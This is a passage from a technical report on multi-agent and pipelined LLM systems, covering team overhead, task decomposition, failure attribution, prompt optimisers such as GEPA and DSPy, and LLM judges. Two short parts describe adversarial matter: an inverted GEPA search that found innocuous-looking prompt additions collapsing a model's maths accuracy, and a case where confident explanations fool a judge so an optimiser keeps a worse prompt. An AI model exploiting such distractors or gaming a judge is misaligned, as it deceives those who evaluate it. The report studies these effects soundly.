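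A financial question about a merger divides more naturally. One worker can read the news and regulatory reports, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations, all without needing each other's results. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent went through such sources one after another and did not cover enough of them.

### Overhead, and two measures of error

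Coordination overhead is the extra number of turns a team takes, as a share of the single agent's turns:

$$O = \frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}}.$$

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead (%) | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285 | 4.4 |
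| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515 | 5.1 |

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. A curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their averages predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. They conclude that in teams of more than three or four, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to reason. But in their test of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

The last column of the table is one of two measures that share the name "error amplification". The task-level measure is simple. With $E$ for the share of tasks that fail,

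$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}.$$

A value above 1 means the team fails more often. Kim and colleagues put the value at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Values for single benchmarks vary more widely. The scores above imply 0.57 for centralised teams on Finance Agent and 1.92 for independent teams on PlanCraft.

The trace-level measure is meant to capture how much extra work coordination failures cause, and Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens in the run records. The large factors that people quote from earlier versions of the paper, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, are trace-level figures. Independent teams cannot have given 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents, because single agents failed at least 37 per cent of the tasks on average on every benchmark. Even a team that failed every task would therefore have a task-level factor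 of at most 2.7.

The trace-level factor is hard to interpret even as a measure of work. Independent agents have the highest factor, although they exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues attribute no coordination failures to them. An independent team is also an unusually weak design because nothing in it compares the three answers, so the factor of 17.2 does not apply to systems that vote on every step, as MAKER did in the Towers of Hanoi.

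### How well the results can be predicted

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate from the strength of the model, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as overhead. In cross-validation, where the regression is fitted to part of the data and used to predict the rest, it explains a little over a third of the variance ($R^2 = 0.373$).

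Most of that comes from simple facts about the model and the task. A regression using only the model's strength, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The full version uses 20 parameters instead of four to gain the remaining 0.013, and it does slightly worse on AIC, a standard score that penalises extra parameters.

Trace-level error amplification has no significant direct effect on success in this regression ($p = 0.658$), but its interaction with single-agent performance is significant, so its effect may depend on how well a single agent does. The lack of a significant direct effect doesn't show that spreading errors are harmless. The regression uses the same amplification factor for a given arrangement on every benchmark, so it has only five different values and can hardly separate the factor from overhead or anything else that differs between arrangements. The success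 rates are clearer evidence. Independent teams were the worst kind of team on five of the six benchmarks, so some form of checking or discussion probably helps.

Kim and colleagues present a ceiling effect as their most robust result. They claim that once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks, adding more agents helps little or does harm. In the regression, this effect is the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. Its $p$-value is 0.004 in the plain analysis, but 0.105 in a stricter one that allows for similarities among configurations from the same benchmark. In support of the ceiling, they cite the direct effect of the single agent's score, which remains significant in the stricter analysis. But that effect is positive, which means only that teams also do well on tasks where single agents do well.

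The scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench support the ceiling more directly. Across 16 pairs of model and benchmark, at least one kind of team beat the single agent whenever the single agent scored below 45 per cent, and no team did when it scored 45 or more, with one exception (GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified). On that benchmark, GPT-5 nano rose from 5 per cent alone to 35 in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70 to 50. Chance probably exaggerates the pattern. Each score comes from 20 problems, so some single-agent scores will be low by bad luck, which makes them easier for the best of four teams to beat.

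A low single-agent score does not by itself predict that a team will help. Single agents scored almost the same on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but centralised teams scored 81 per cent higher than single agents on Finance Agent and 19 per cent lower on Terminal-Bench.

The regression correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. That seems better than its $R^2$ suggests, but these configurations came from benchmarks that were also in the fitted data. Kim and colleagues then tried three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. The regression predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but it was not the best for any of them.

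### Dividing long lists

Kim and colleagues varied who works on a job. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, used a single model and varied whether it divides the problem. Their method works like this:

1. A call either lists sub-problems or reports that the problem is small enough to solve directly.
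2. The program repeats this for every sub-problem until only small ones remain.
3. Separate calls solve the small problems.
4. Further calls merge the answers, level by level, into an answer to the original problem.

Sub-problems can depend on each other. In one example, the task is to replace each name in "Lucy, Abdou, Olivier" with its length plus one, reverse the list and return the first two items. The model makes the replacement one sub-problem, labelled P-1, and the reversal another, which refers to the first answer as P-1. The program requests the reversal only after it has that answer, 5, 6, 8, and the final result is 8, 6. Each call that divides a problem receives only that problem's description, so the description must contain all the information needed to solve it.

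The comparison used Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, with 100 problems at each length. It tested division against chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting. To use a similar amount of computation, these two methods were run several times on each problem, and the model then chose the most consistent answer. The first task was to join the letters at a given position in each word of a list. When the prompts included worked examples of that task, division did better than the other methods once lists reached somewhere between 20 and 50 words. With examples of unrelated tasks, lists had to reach between 10 and 20 words. On a second task, which replaces words with their lengths and reverses the list, they had to reach between five and seven. Below these lengths, the other two methods did as well or better.

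Dividing the work also took less time, so the alternatives were not short of computation. They may have used it poorly, though, because voting only on complete answers helps little with long chains of steps.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also worked out when division can help. Let $a$ be the chance of solving a problem directly, $d$ the chance of dividing it correctly, $m$ the chance of merging correctly, and $u_i$ the chance of solving sub-problem $i$. If all of these have to go right, then

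$$P(\text{correct after division}) = d\,m\,u_1 u_2 \cdots u_w.$$

No factor is greater than 1, so the product cannot exceed $dm$ or any single $u_i$. Dividing the problem can therefore beat a direct attempt only if dividing and merging together are easier than solving it directly ($dm > a$) and each part is easier than the whole (every $u_i > a$).

Dividing a problem can lower the success rate even when both conditions hold. Suppose $a = 0.40$, $d = 0.98$ and $m = 0.95$, so that $dm$ is about 0.93. If each of two halves succeeds with probability 0.70, the divided method succeeds 46 per cent of the time, which is better than 40 per cent, but if each succeeds with probability 0.60, the figure falls to 34 per cent.

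The formula does not account for repair. The merging prompt allowed the model to correct mistakes in the partial answers, and in some runs the model detected that a sub-problem was missing its data and solved the original problem directly. In those cases the result no longer depended on the accuracy of the partial answers. This is possible only if the merging call receives the original problem as well as the partial answers.

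### A form to fill in, or a set of tools

Besides the number of agents, a programmer chooses how much freedom each call has. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested this choice on static analysis, the examination of source code without running it. The tool Joern turns a program into a searchable graph, but users must write their searches in a specialised query language that few programmers know. Narasimhan compared three ways for a language model to answer a plain-language request, such as tracing how user input reaches a database call.

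In the direct design, the model writes the query itself, with a syntax guide and worked examples in its prompt. If the query fails to run, the model is given the error message and can try again, up to three attempts in all.

The constrained design never shows the model the query language. Instead, the model fills in a form, a data object with fixed fields for the type of query (one of five), the start and end of a data flow (three possible kinds), filters, and the output columns (ten possible). For the database example, it has to enter the parameter of a named method as the start and a call named "execute" as the end. Ordinary code checks the form and turns it into a query. The model again has up to three attempts to produce a valid form. In this report's terms, the design is a pipeline of one prompt-defined function and ordinary code.

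The third design is an agent with five tools. One finds methods, one finds calls, one traces data flow, one finds what can reach a given point, and one runs any query the model writes. At each step the model picks a tool and its arguments, reads the result and decides what to do next. It has at most ten steps, and it writes the final answer itself, as text.

The benchmark has 20 tasks on two Java programs, and each model attempted every task three times. The table gives the percentage of correct results.

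| Model | Direct query | Form and code | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3 | 58.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 55.0 | Excluded after technical failures |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 |

With Qwen 72B, the agent used about eight times as many tokens as the constrained design on average, and it solved no task that the constrained design could not. It failed by reasoning wrongly about long tool results, exploring until its steps ran out, or misreporting a correct tool result. Between a third and a half of the small models' attempts at the form failed, mostly because the form was invalid.

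Narasimhan suggests that errors compound over the agent's steps, and calculates that 4.8 steps, each 90 per cent accurate, would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. This is close to the constrained design's score but far above the agent's 25 per cent. Compounding alone would explain the agent's 25 per cent only if each step were about 75 per cent accurate.

The constrained design also had more help from its author. Narasimhan wrote the code behind the form to cover all the benchmark's tasks, so a person had worked out in advance which kinds of query were possible. With Qwen 72B, this helped on data-flow tasks, where the constrained design got 15 of 21 attempts right and the direct design got seven. On the other two kinds of task together, the difference was a single attempt. The form has separate fields for the two ends of a data flow, so much of the work of dividing the task is already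 done.

The scoring put the agent at some disadvantage, because its written answer had to match Joern's output, while the other designs were scored by comparing query results. A more lenient rule raised the agent's score from 25 to 35 per cent, still the lowest of the three. The models tested were older open-weight ones, and stronger models might use the tools better. The result supports using a form with code behind it when somebody can list the possible requests in advance. It provides little evidence about open-ended work, which Narasimhan excludes from the claim.

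### Training on parts and training on wholes

A programmer who wants one model to do a whole job can also train it, either on the whole job or on its parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. In its experiments, an atomic task is one operation on given data, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3 to get 1, 2, 4, 3 (positions count from 0). A compound task is a series of such operations, where only the final result counts. If the next operations delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, the answer is 2, 5, 4, 3.

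He and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on atomic tasks and another on compound tasks, with five kinds of data structure. Both copies trained for the same number of steps and were rewarded only for correct final answers. Atomic training often improved performance on atomic tasks but did not reliably help with compound ones. Compound training greatly improved performance on compound tasks and mostly maintained or improved it on atomic ones. Two other small models showed the same pattern on chains that mixed insertions and deletions. The gap was widest on a task that splits into branches the model must later merge. The copy trained on that task's atomic parts was almost perfect on them, but its performance fell to nearly zero on longer versions of the compound task.

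Their explanation combines error compounding with coverage, the extent to which training contains the situations that arise later. Let $q(c)$ be the share of atomic training tasks in which situation $c$ appears, and $\mu_t(c)$ the probability that it comes up at step $t$ of a compound task with no mistakes so far. The coverage factor for $T$ steps is

$$C = \max_c \frac{\mu_1(c) + \cdots + \mu_T(c)}{q(c)},$$

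and if the error rate on atomic tasks is $\varepsilon$, the chance of failing a compound task is at most $C\varepsilon$.

If the situations are equally common in both kinds of task, $C$ equals $T$. A ten-step task with an atomic error rate of 1 per cent then fails at most 10 per cent of the time, about what the $p^n$ model predicts. The limit can be far higher if coverage is poor. Suppose one situation comes up once in every compound task but in only one of a thousand atomic training tasks. A model that always gets that situation wrong and all others right has an atomic error rate of 0.1 per cent but fails every compound task.

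In the other direction, a model's failure rate on compound tasks can limit its failure rate on atomic tasks, however many steps the compound tasks have. The first step of a compound task is itself an atomic task. If a wrong first step always ruins the result, a model that fails 10 per cent of compound tasks can get at most 10 per cent of first steps wrong. The same limit applies to separate atomic tasks as long as they resemble those first steps.

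The argument gives worst-case limits. It explains how good parts can fail to make a good whole, but it doesn't show that this caused the measured gap. Unequal practice may also have contributed. Each compound training task had five to ten operations, so the copy trained on them saw far more operations in the same number of training steps. On the branching task, the model was already close to perfect on the parts before training, so atomic training had little left to improve.

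A trial on requests that need several tool calls had a similar outcome, although the calls did not use each other's results. Recognising that a request needs several calls may be a separate skill to learn, much as keeping the total was a separate piece of work in the running sums.

This favours training and testing a single agent that does everything on whole jobs. A pipeline can avoid part of the difficulty, because ordinary code carries the data between operations and each call handles only an atomic task. A model that does single operations well but whole jobs poorly may therefore work well in a pipeline.

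### Which problems suit one agent

The best argument for using a single agent, when one can do the job, is that it has everything it has learned in its own history, while a team has to pass knowledge on in messages that leave things out. Wu and colleagues saw this problem when separate calls treated a speaker's quiet voice and her bored audience as unrelated. If each action changes the situation for the next one, the agents also have to keep each other up to date, and every update is another step that can fail.

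A long history also causes problems, such as the repeated mistakes in the running sums, and short calls avoid them. Separate parts can run at the same time, and a program can check the output at each handover or put it to a vote. Teams also do not always lose context. When Kim and colleagues sorted the errors by kind, they found that centralised teams failed to use established information in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for the baseline.

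Whether the parts of a task need each other's results best separates the large gains from the large losses. Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score, but it doesn't separate them well, since Finance Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same score (0.407 and 0.419). The score is also no use for prediction, because it partly reflects how badly teams had done on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues suspected that having many tools favours a single agent, but that effect disappears in the stricter analysis, and decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on Workbench, which has 16 tools.

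Whether dividing a problem helps also depends on its size relative to what one call can handle. Dividing a list of ten words did not help Llama 3 70B, but dividing a list of 50 helped a good deal. A stronger model could presumably handle longer lists in one call, so a division that helps this year may not help next year. A programmer can test whether division helps by measuring, on a sample of real jobs, how often one call solves the whole job and how often several calls correctly divide it, solve the parts and merge the results.

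Whether parts are independent can depend on what each call receives. In the museum example, a separate call can check the claim of 1,000 visitors a day because it also gets the annual report, which contains the yearly total. If a programmer saved tokens by giving that call only the claim and a page about opening hours, the check would depend on another claim in the press note, and the call could not find the error.

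## Finding the step that failed, and tuning a whole pipeline

If the editor in the museum example receives a wrong verdict on the press note, any of the three calls may have caused it. Working out which part of a system is responsible for a final result is called the credit assignment problem. Training algorithms for neural networks solve it with derivatives, which show how much each weight contributed to an error. Text passed between calls has no derivative, so programmers need other evidence.

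A call tested separately can do well on its test inputs but badly on the inputs it receives in the pipeline.

### Two good calls and a worse pipeline

Suppose a British office uses two calls to process letters. Call 1 finds the date of a letter, and call 2 works out the deadline for a reply, 14 days later. Call 1 finds the right date in 90 of 100 letters and writes it month first, so 3 April becomes 04/03. The programmer tuned call 2 on these outputs, and call 2 turns every correct date into the correct deadline, so the pipeline is right 90 per cent of the time.

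The programmer then writes a better prompt for call 1. With the new prompt, call 1 finds the right date in 98 letters but writes it day first, as the letters do. Call 2 still reads dates month first. It gets 17/04 right because there is no seventeenth month, but it takes 03/04 for 4 March. Call 2 can misread 132 of the 365 dates in a year this way, about 36 per cent. It therefore misreads about 35 of the 98 correct dates, and the pipeline's accuracy drops to 63 per cent.

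| Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 1 alone (%) | Call 2 alone (%) | End-to-end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| New | Old | 98 | 100 | 63 |
| Old | Retuned for day first | 90 | 100 | 57 |
| New | Retuned for day first | 98 | 100 | 98 |

The separate tests miss the fault if the test for call 1 accepts any correct date and the test for call 2 uses the format that call was tuned for. A programmer who changes one call at a time and keeps only improvements would also leave the pipeline at 90 per cent, because either change alone makes it worse.

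One could blame either call. Call 1 succeeded if its task was to find the date, but failed if its task was to supply the date in the form call 2 requires.

### Reading traces and splitting the weak step

Ought, the research organisation that developed the literature-review tool Elicit, looked for faulty steps by hand. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe the procedure:

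1. Divide the task into a few calls.
2. Run the pipeline on inputs with known answers and mark the results.
3. For each failure, read the trace, which is the record of every call's input and output, to find the step that went wrong.
4. Split that step further or change its prompt, and run the pipeline again.

In their first pipeline, a small ranking model selected the paragraph of a scientific paper that seemed most relevant to a question, and a GPT-3 model answered from that paragraph. The table gives accuracy on test data they had not used for the repairs.

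| Task | Answers tested | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a clinical trial used a placebo | 48 | 71 | 98 |
| What the placebo was | 20 | 25 | 65 |
| How well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53 | 70 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38 | 69 |

On the third task, 51 of the wrong answers wrongly claimed that the paper did not mention the matter. In all 51 cases, the selection step had chosen a paragraph that did not contain the answer. When Reppert and colleagues replaced the output of the selection step with the right paragraphs, accuracy rose from 53 to 77 per cent. Perfect selection would still have left 23 per cent of the answers wrong, so the answering step needed fixing too. It often left out figures that an expert would include, and adding worked examples to the prompt helped.

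This kind of substitution measures how much a step matters while the rest of the pipeline stays the same, and the result can change when another step does. Reppert and colleagues tried an extra call that reread the selected paragraphs and discarded the unnecessary ones. It raised accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent on listing a paper's experiments, but lowered it from 61 to 54 per cent on a task about how well participants kept to the treatment. With worked examples added to the selection step, the extra call instead lowered accuracy on the first task from 65 to 55 per cent and raised it on the second from 55 to 58 per cent. The test sets were small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

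Traces can also show which part of a repair improved the results. The improved pipeline followed a researcher's reasoning through the groups in a trial to decide whether it used a placebo, and also checked every paragraph separately. Almost all the improvement came from checking the paragraphs. A simple keyword search scored 94 per cent on the same question, close to the pipeline's 98, but it described the placebo correctly only 10 per cent of the time.

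### Naming the failure, the agent and the step

Ought's method needs known answers and a person with time to read traces. Agents' traces are often much longer, and researchers have tried to make reading them more systematic. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 kinds of failure found in runs of seven multi-agent systems. The list, called MAST, groups them into faults in a system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor or missing checks of the result. The failures include repeating a finished step and ignoring another agent's message. Kim and colleagues used MAST to sort errors when they compared single agents with teams.

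A list like this is useful only if different readers apply it in the same way. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two readers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Human annotators reached 0.88 with MAST. If they would have agreed on half the labels by chance, this means that they agreed on 94 per cent. A language model acting as judge, which made it practical to label a collection of 1,642 traces, reached 0.77 with examples in its prompt and 0.58 without them.

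Other researchers found agreement harder to reach. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), initial agreement was about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases. Two people working independently later reached 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the part of the label. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because causes can interact. The right list of failures also depends on the kind of system. Some of MAST's failures, such as losing the conversation history, are defined for agents that share one process, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) leaves them out for agents that each keep their own context.

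Failure labels can guide repairs. Cemri and colleagues report gains of 9.4 and 15.6 per cent from two changes to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. In a later post with IBM Research, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to agents that handle faults in computer systems, because a benchmark's single success rate did not show where the agents failed. But a label such as "step repetition" does not show which agent's prompt to change.

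*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can name the agent responsible for a failure and the exact step that failed. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. An algorithm generated 126 of these systems, and the other, Magentic-One, is a team of five agents built by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled these by discussion.

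The expert annotators looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The formal definition assumes that the actions after the mistake are corrected too. Read literally, it makes the first mistake in any failed run decisive, even a harmless one, so the annotators still had to judge which mistakes were serious.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for the mistake in each trace in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the mistake. The following percentages average the results with and without the correct final answer in the prompt.

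| Method | Right agent, generated systems | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| One step at a time | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

Reading the whole trace was the best method for identifying the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. The best average accuracy for identifying the exact step was 14.2 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for guessing. On the generated systems, whose traces had at most ten steps, all three methods were worse than guessing at identifying the step when GPT-4o was not given the correct answer. On the longest traces, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

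Combining two methods helped somewhat. When GPT-4o read the whole trace to name an agent and then examined only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3 per cent of Magentic-One failures. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 13.8 per cent by reading one step at a time. These models are old, and researchers have since proposed more elaborate methods, such as *DCFA* (2026), which uses ideas from causal inference.

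Even poor individual judgements can be useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one in Magentic-One that made the most decisive errors. That may be enough for a programmer to decide which prompt to work on next.

### Whether a repair fixed the fault

The annotators of Who&When had to imagine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Its software records the result of every model call and tool call in a run. It can then replay the recorded results up to a chosen point, make a change there, and let the agents continue normally.

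Rerunning the task up to three times led to success in 6.9 per cent of 536 failures by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. The success rate was lower when the system was asked to reflect on its failed answer (4.3 per cent) or when a separate critic advised it (3.7 per cent).

A rerun can also succeed without fixing anything. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages the agents retrieved did not contain the data. After two kinds of feedback, the system reported that it could not find the answer. The plain rerun answered 30 per cent, based on general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted it.

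Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repetitions failed. The model ran at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of tokens, but its outputs and the websites still varied. A developer who changes a prompt and reruns one failed task therefore learns very little from a success.

Their own method checks for symptoms during a run, such as repeated actions or a conflict between the plan and the result. When a model judge finds a step suspicious enough, the software returns to that step and adds an instruction aimed at the symptom. One such intervention repaired 20.1 per cent of the failures, compared with 3.7 per cent for an intervention at a random step. The experiment does not separate the effect of choosing the step from the effect of the specific instruction. It also covered only failed runs, so it does not measure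 any harm from false alarms in runs that would have succeeded.

### Tuning every prompt from one final score

Instead of diagnosing which step failed, a developer can try many versions of the prompts and keep those that raise the final score. Demonstrate–Search–Predict (DSP), which Reppert and colleagues listed, was one of the first tools for building such pipelines. Its developers at Stanford followed it with DSPy, in which a programmer defines each call, or module, by its inputs and outputs, and an optimiser chooses the wording of the prompt.

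With $\Pi$ for the prompts of all the modules, $\Phi$ for the pipeline, $x$ for an input, $m$ for whatever is needed to mark the answer, and $\mu$ for the score, the aim is

$$\Pi^* = \arg\max_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi),\,m)\big].$$

DSPy can produce worked examples for a pipeline's intermediate modules by scoring only the final output. It runs the pipeline on training inputs and keeps the runs with good final scores. What each module received and produced in those runs becomes an example for its prompt. But a run can reach the right answer despite a bad intermediate step, and the bad step then becomes an example too.

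MIPROv2, a later DSPy optimiser, also has a language model propose several instructions for each module. It tries combinations of instructions and examples across all modules, and uses their scores to estimate which untried combinations are likely to score well. In the letters example, it could change both calls together and reach 98 per cent without passing through a worse version.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, made more use of the traces. Their optimiser repeats these steps until it has used up a fixed number of runs:

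1. Choose one version of the pipeline and run it on a few training inputs.
2. Take the next module in turn, and give a language model its prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
3. Have the model write a new prompt for that module.
4. Run the new version on the same inputs. If the score has improved, keep it and test it on a larger validation set.

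GEPA keeps every version that is best on at least one validation example, unless another version makes it redundant. It starts from one of these, favouring those that are best on many examples, rather than always using the version with the best average. In a test on four benchmarks, this approach gained 12.4 points over the original prompts, about twice as much as always starting from the version with the best average.

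One of the pipelines answers questions that need two searches. The original prompt for the second search just asked for a query, given the question and a summary of the first result. GEPA's version adds an instruction to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region. The new prompt describes what the rest of the pipeline needs from this call.

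That could also solve the problem in the letters example. GEPA would reject a new prompt for call 1 that only found more dates, because the final score would drop. But the model that rewrites the prompt is given the trace of the whole pipeline, so it might add an instruction to write the month first, which would raise accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent.

The table shows test scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that trains the model's weights on the final score alone. It had 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051.

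| Method | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | AIME-2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 20.0 | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| GEPA with merging | 64.3 | 28.2 | 51.7 | 86.3 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 |

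GEPA's largest gains were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the pipelines search for documents in several rounds. It gained less on the two mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO outperformed it on AIME-2025. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0. Much of their content therefore applied to the task rather than to one model.

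Merging takes two versions of a pipeline that have improved different modules and combines the better version of each module. This raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average slightly, but on IFBench Qwen3 8B scored ten points lower than with plain GEPA, and lower than with the original prompts. The modules may have come to depend on the ones they were tuned with, as in the letters example. Agrawal and colleagues instead attribute the result to the timing of the merges. A simpler explanation could also be luck, since GEPA returns whichever version scores best on the validation set, and a version can do well there by chance.

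A final score can also hide what kind of failure occurred. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for harmless-looking additions that lowered the score. A prompt with a few facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76 to 10 per cent. The researchers read the outputs and found that most ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, a failure that the score alone could not distinguish from errors in mathematics.

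### Rewriting the pipeline

An optimiser that changes only prompts cannot repair a pipeline whose steps are too large or in the wrong order. *DocETL* (2024) describes a system that also changes the steps. Users write a pipeline of operations on documents, such as extracting every complaint from a set of interviews and grouping similar ones. Agents then rewrite the pipeline using 13 general rules, many of which divide an error-prone operation into simpler ones. Other agents evaluate the results. The system starts with the whole pipeline and then works on its parts, splitting operations further where this seems worthwhile.

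For example, DocETL can split a long contract into chunks and process each in its own call. A chunk that mentions "the Supplier" may not contain the term's definition, so DocETL's gather operation adds context from other parts of the document.

The search cannot cover every possible pipeline, and *DocETL* concedes that finding the best one is impossible. The system relies on a language model to compare variants because it does not have known answers for every document.

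LOTUS, the system in *Semantic Operators* (2024), provides operations like those of a database, but the user states the conditions in ordinary language, such as "keep all papers that report a negative result." Each operation has a thorough but slow reference procedure, called the gold algorithm. LOTUS looks for a faster procedure whose results stay close to those of the reference, with a statistical guarantee of how close.

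A cascade can save work by having a cheap model handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a better model. The savings can be large when the reference procedure compares every item in one list with every item in another. Matching 1,000 medical articles with 1,000 possible drug reactions this way would take a million calls. On a task of this type, LOTUS ran 1,000 times faster than its reference procedure.

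The guarantee is about matching the reference, which can be wrong. If the reference is right on 90 per cent of records and the fast procedure matches it on 95 per cent, the fast procedure is right on at least 85 per cent. The guarantee also applies to each operation separately, not to the whole pipeline. If three operations run in a row and each departs from its reference on at most 5 per cent of records, the pipeline is guaranteed to match the reference pipeline on at least 85 per cent. With twenty such operations, there would be no guarantee.

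Newer systems have mostly reduced costs. *When Plans Change Answers* (2026) reviews several of them. Abacus estimates the quality and cost of different ways to carry out each operation and looks for the best trade-offs. Larch learns the order in which to apply a set of conditions, so that an early answer can make later calls unnecessary. iPDB rearranges model calls within an ordinary database. Neither Larch nor iPDB lets the user set an accuracy target for the final output. DocETL measures the quality of whole plans but does not model how errors spread from one operation to the next. An ordinary database can choose the plan that uses the fewest resources because all valid plans return the same rows, but when language models evaluate the conditions, two plans for the same request may return different answers.

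### When the judge is wrong

Many of these methods use a language model to mark outputs or label failures. Suppose a pipeline is right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts right answers with probability $s$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. The measured accuracy is then

$$\hat{a} = a s + (1-a) f.$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, a pipeline that is right 70 per cent of the time scores 69 per cent. But the judge multiplies every difference in accuracy by $s - f = 0.7$, so an improvement to 75 per cent raises the score by only 3.5 points. A developer needs about twice as many test cases as with an error-free judge to detect the improvement.

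The damage is greater if a change to the pipeline also changes the judge's error rate. Suppose a new prompt produces more confident explanations. True accuracy falls from 70 to 65 per cent, but the judge, which still accepts 90 per cent of correct answers, now accepts half of the wrong ones instead of a fifth. The measured score rises from 69 to $0.65 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.5 = 76$ per cent, so an optimiser keeps the worse prompt. An optimiser that tries hundreds of prompts is more likely to find one like this than a person who tries three.

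Luan and colleagues audited 72 decisions by the judge that determined whether a repeated run had reproduced the original failure. They confirmed 64, found five clear errors and were uncertain about three. In all five errors the judge missed a genuine repetition, and more test cases would not remove a bias in one direction.

The judge is also a prompt-defined function and needs tuning. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes 14 rounds of changes to a prompt that labels agents' failures, checked against human labels. Changes that each edited one definition could be combined successfully, but changes that edited several at once could not. Even a well-tuned judge needs to be checked again when the pipeline changes. In the example of the confident explanations, an audit of the old prompt's outputs would still have given $f = 0.2$, and only human marks on the new prompt's outputs would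 have shown the increase to 0.5.

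## Tasks measured by human working time

Disk moves and words in a running sum are easy to count, but most jobs have no such unit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It then fits a curve to a model's results, relating the model's success rate to this human working time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the working time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way. Both horizons refer to human working time, and the model itself usually works several times faster.

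### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced that suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from a collection named HCAST, and five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The tasks take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

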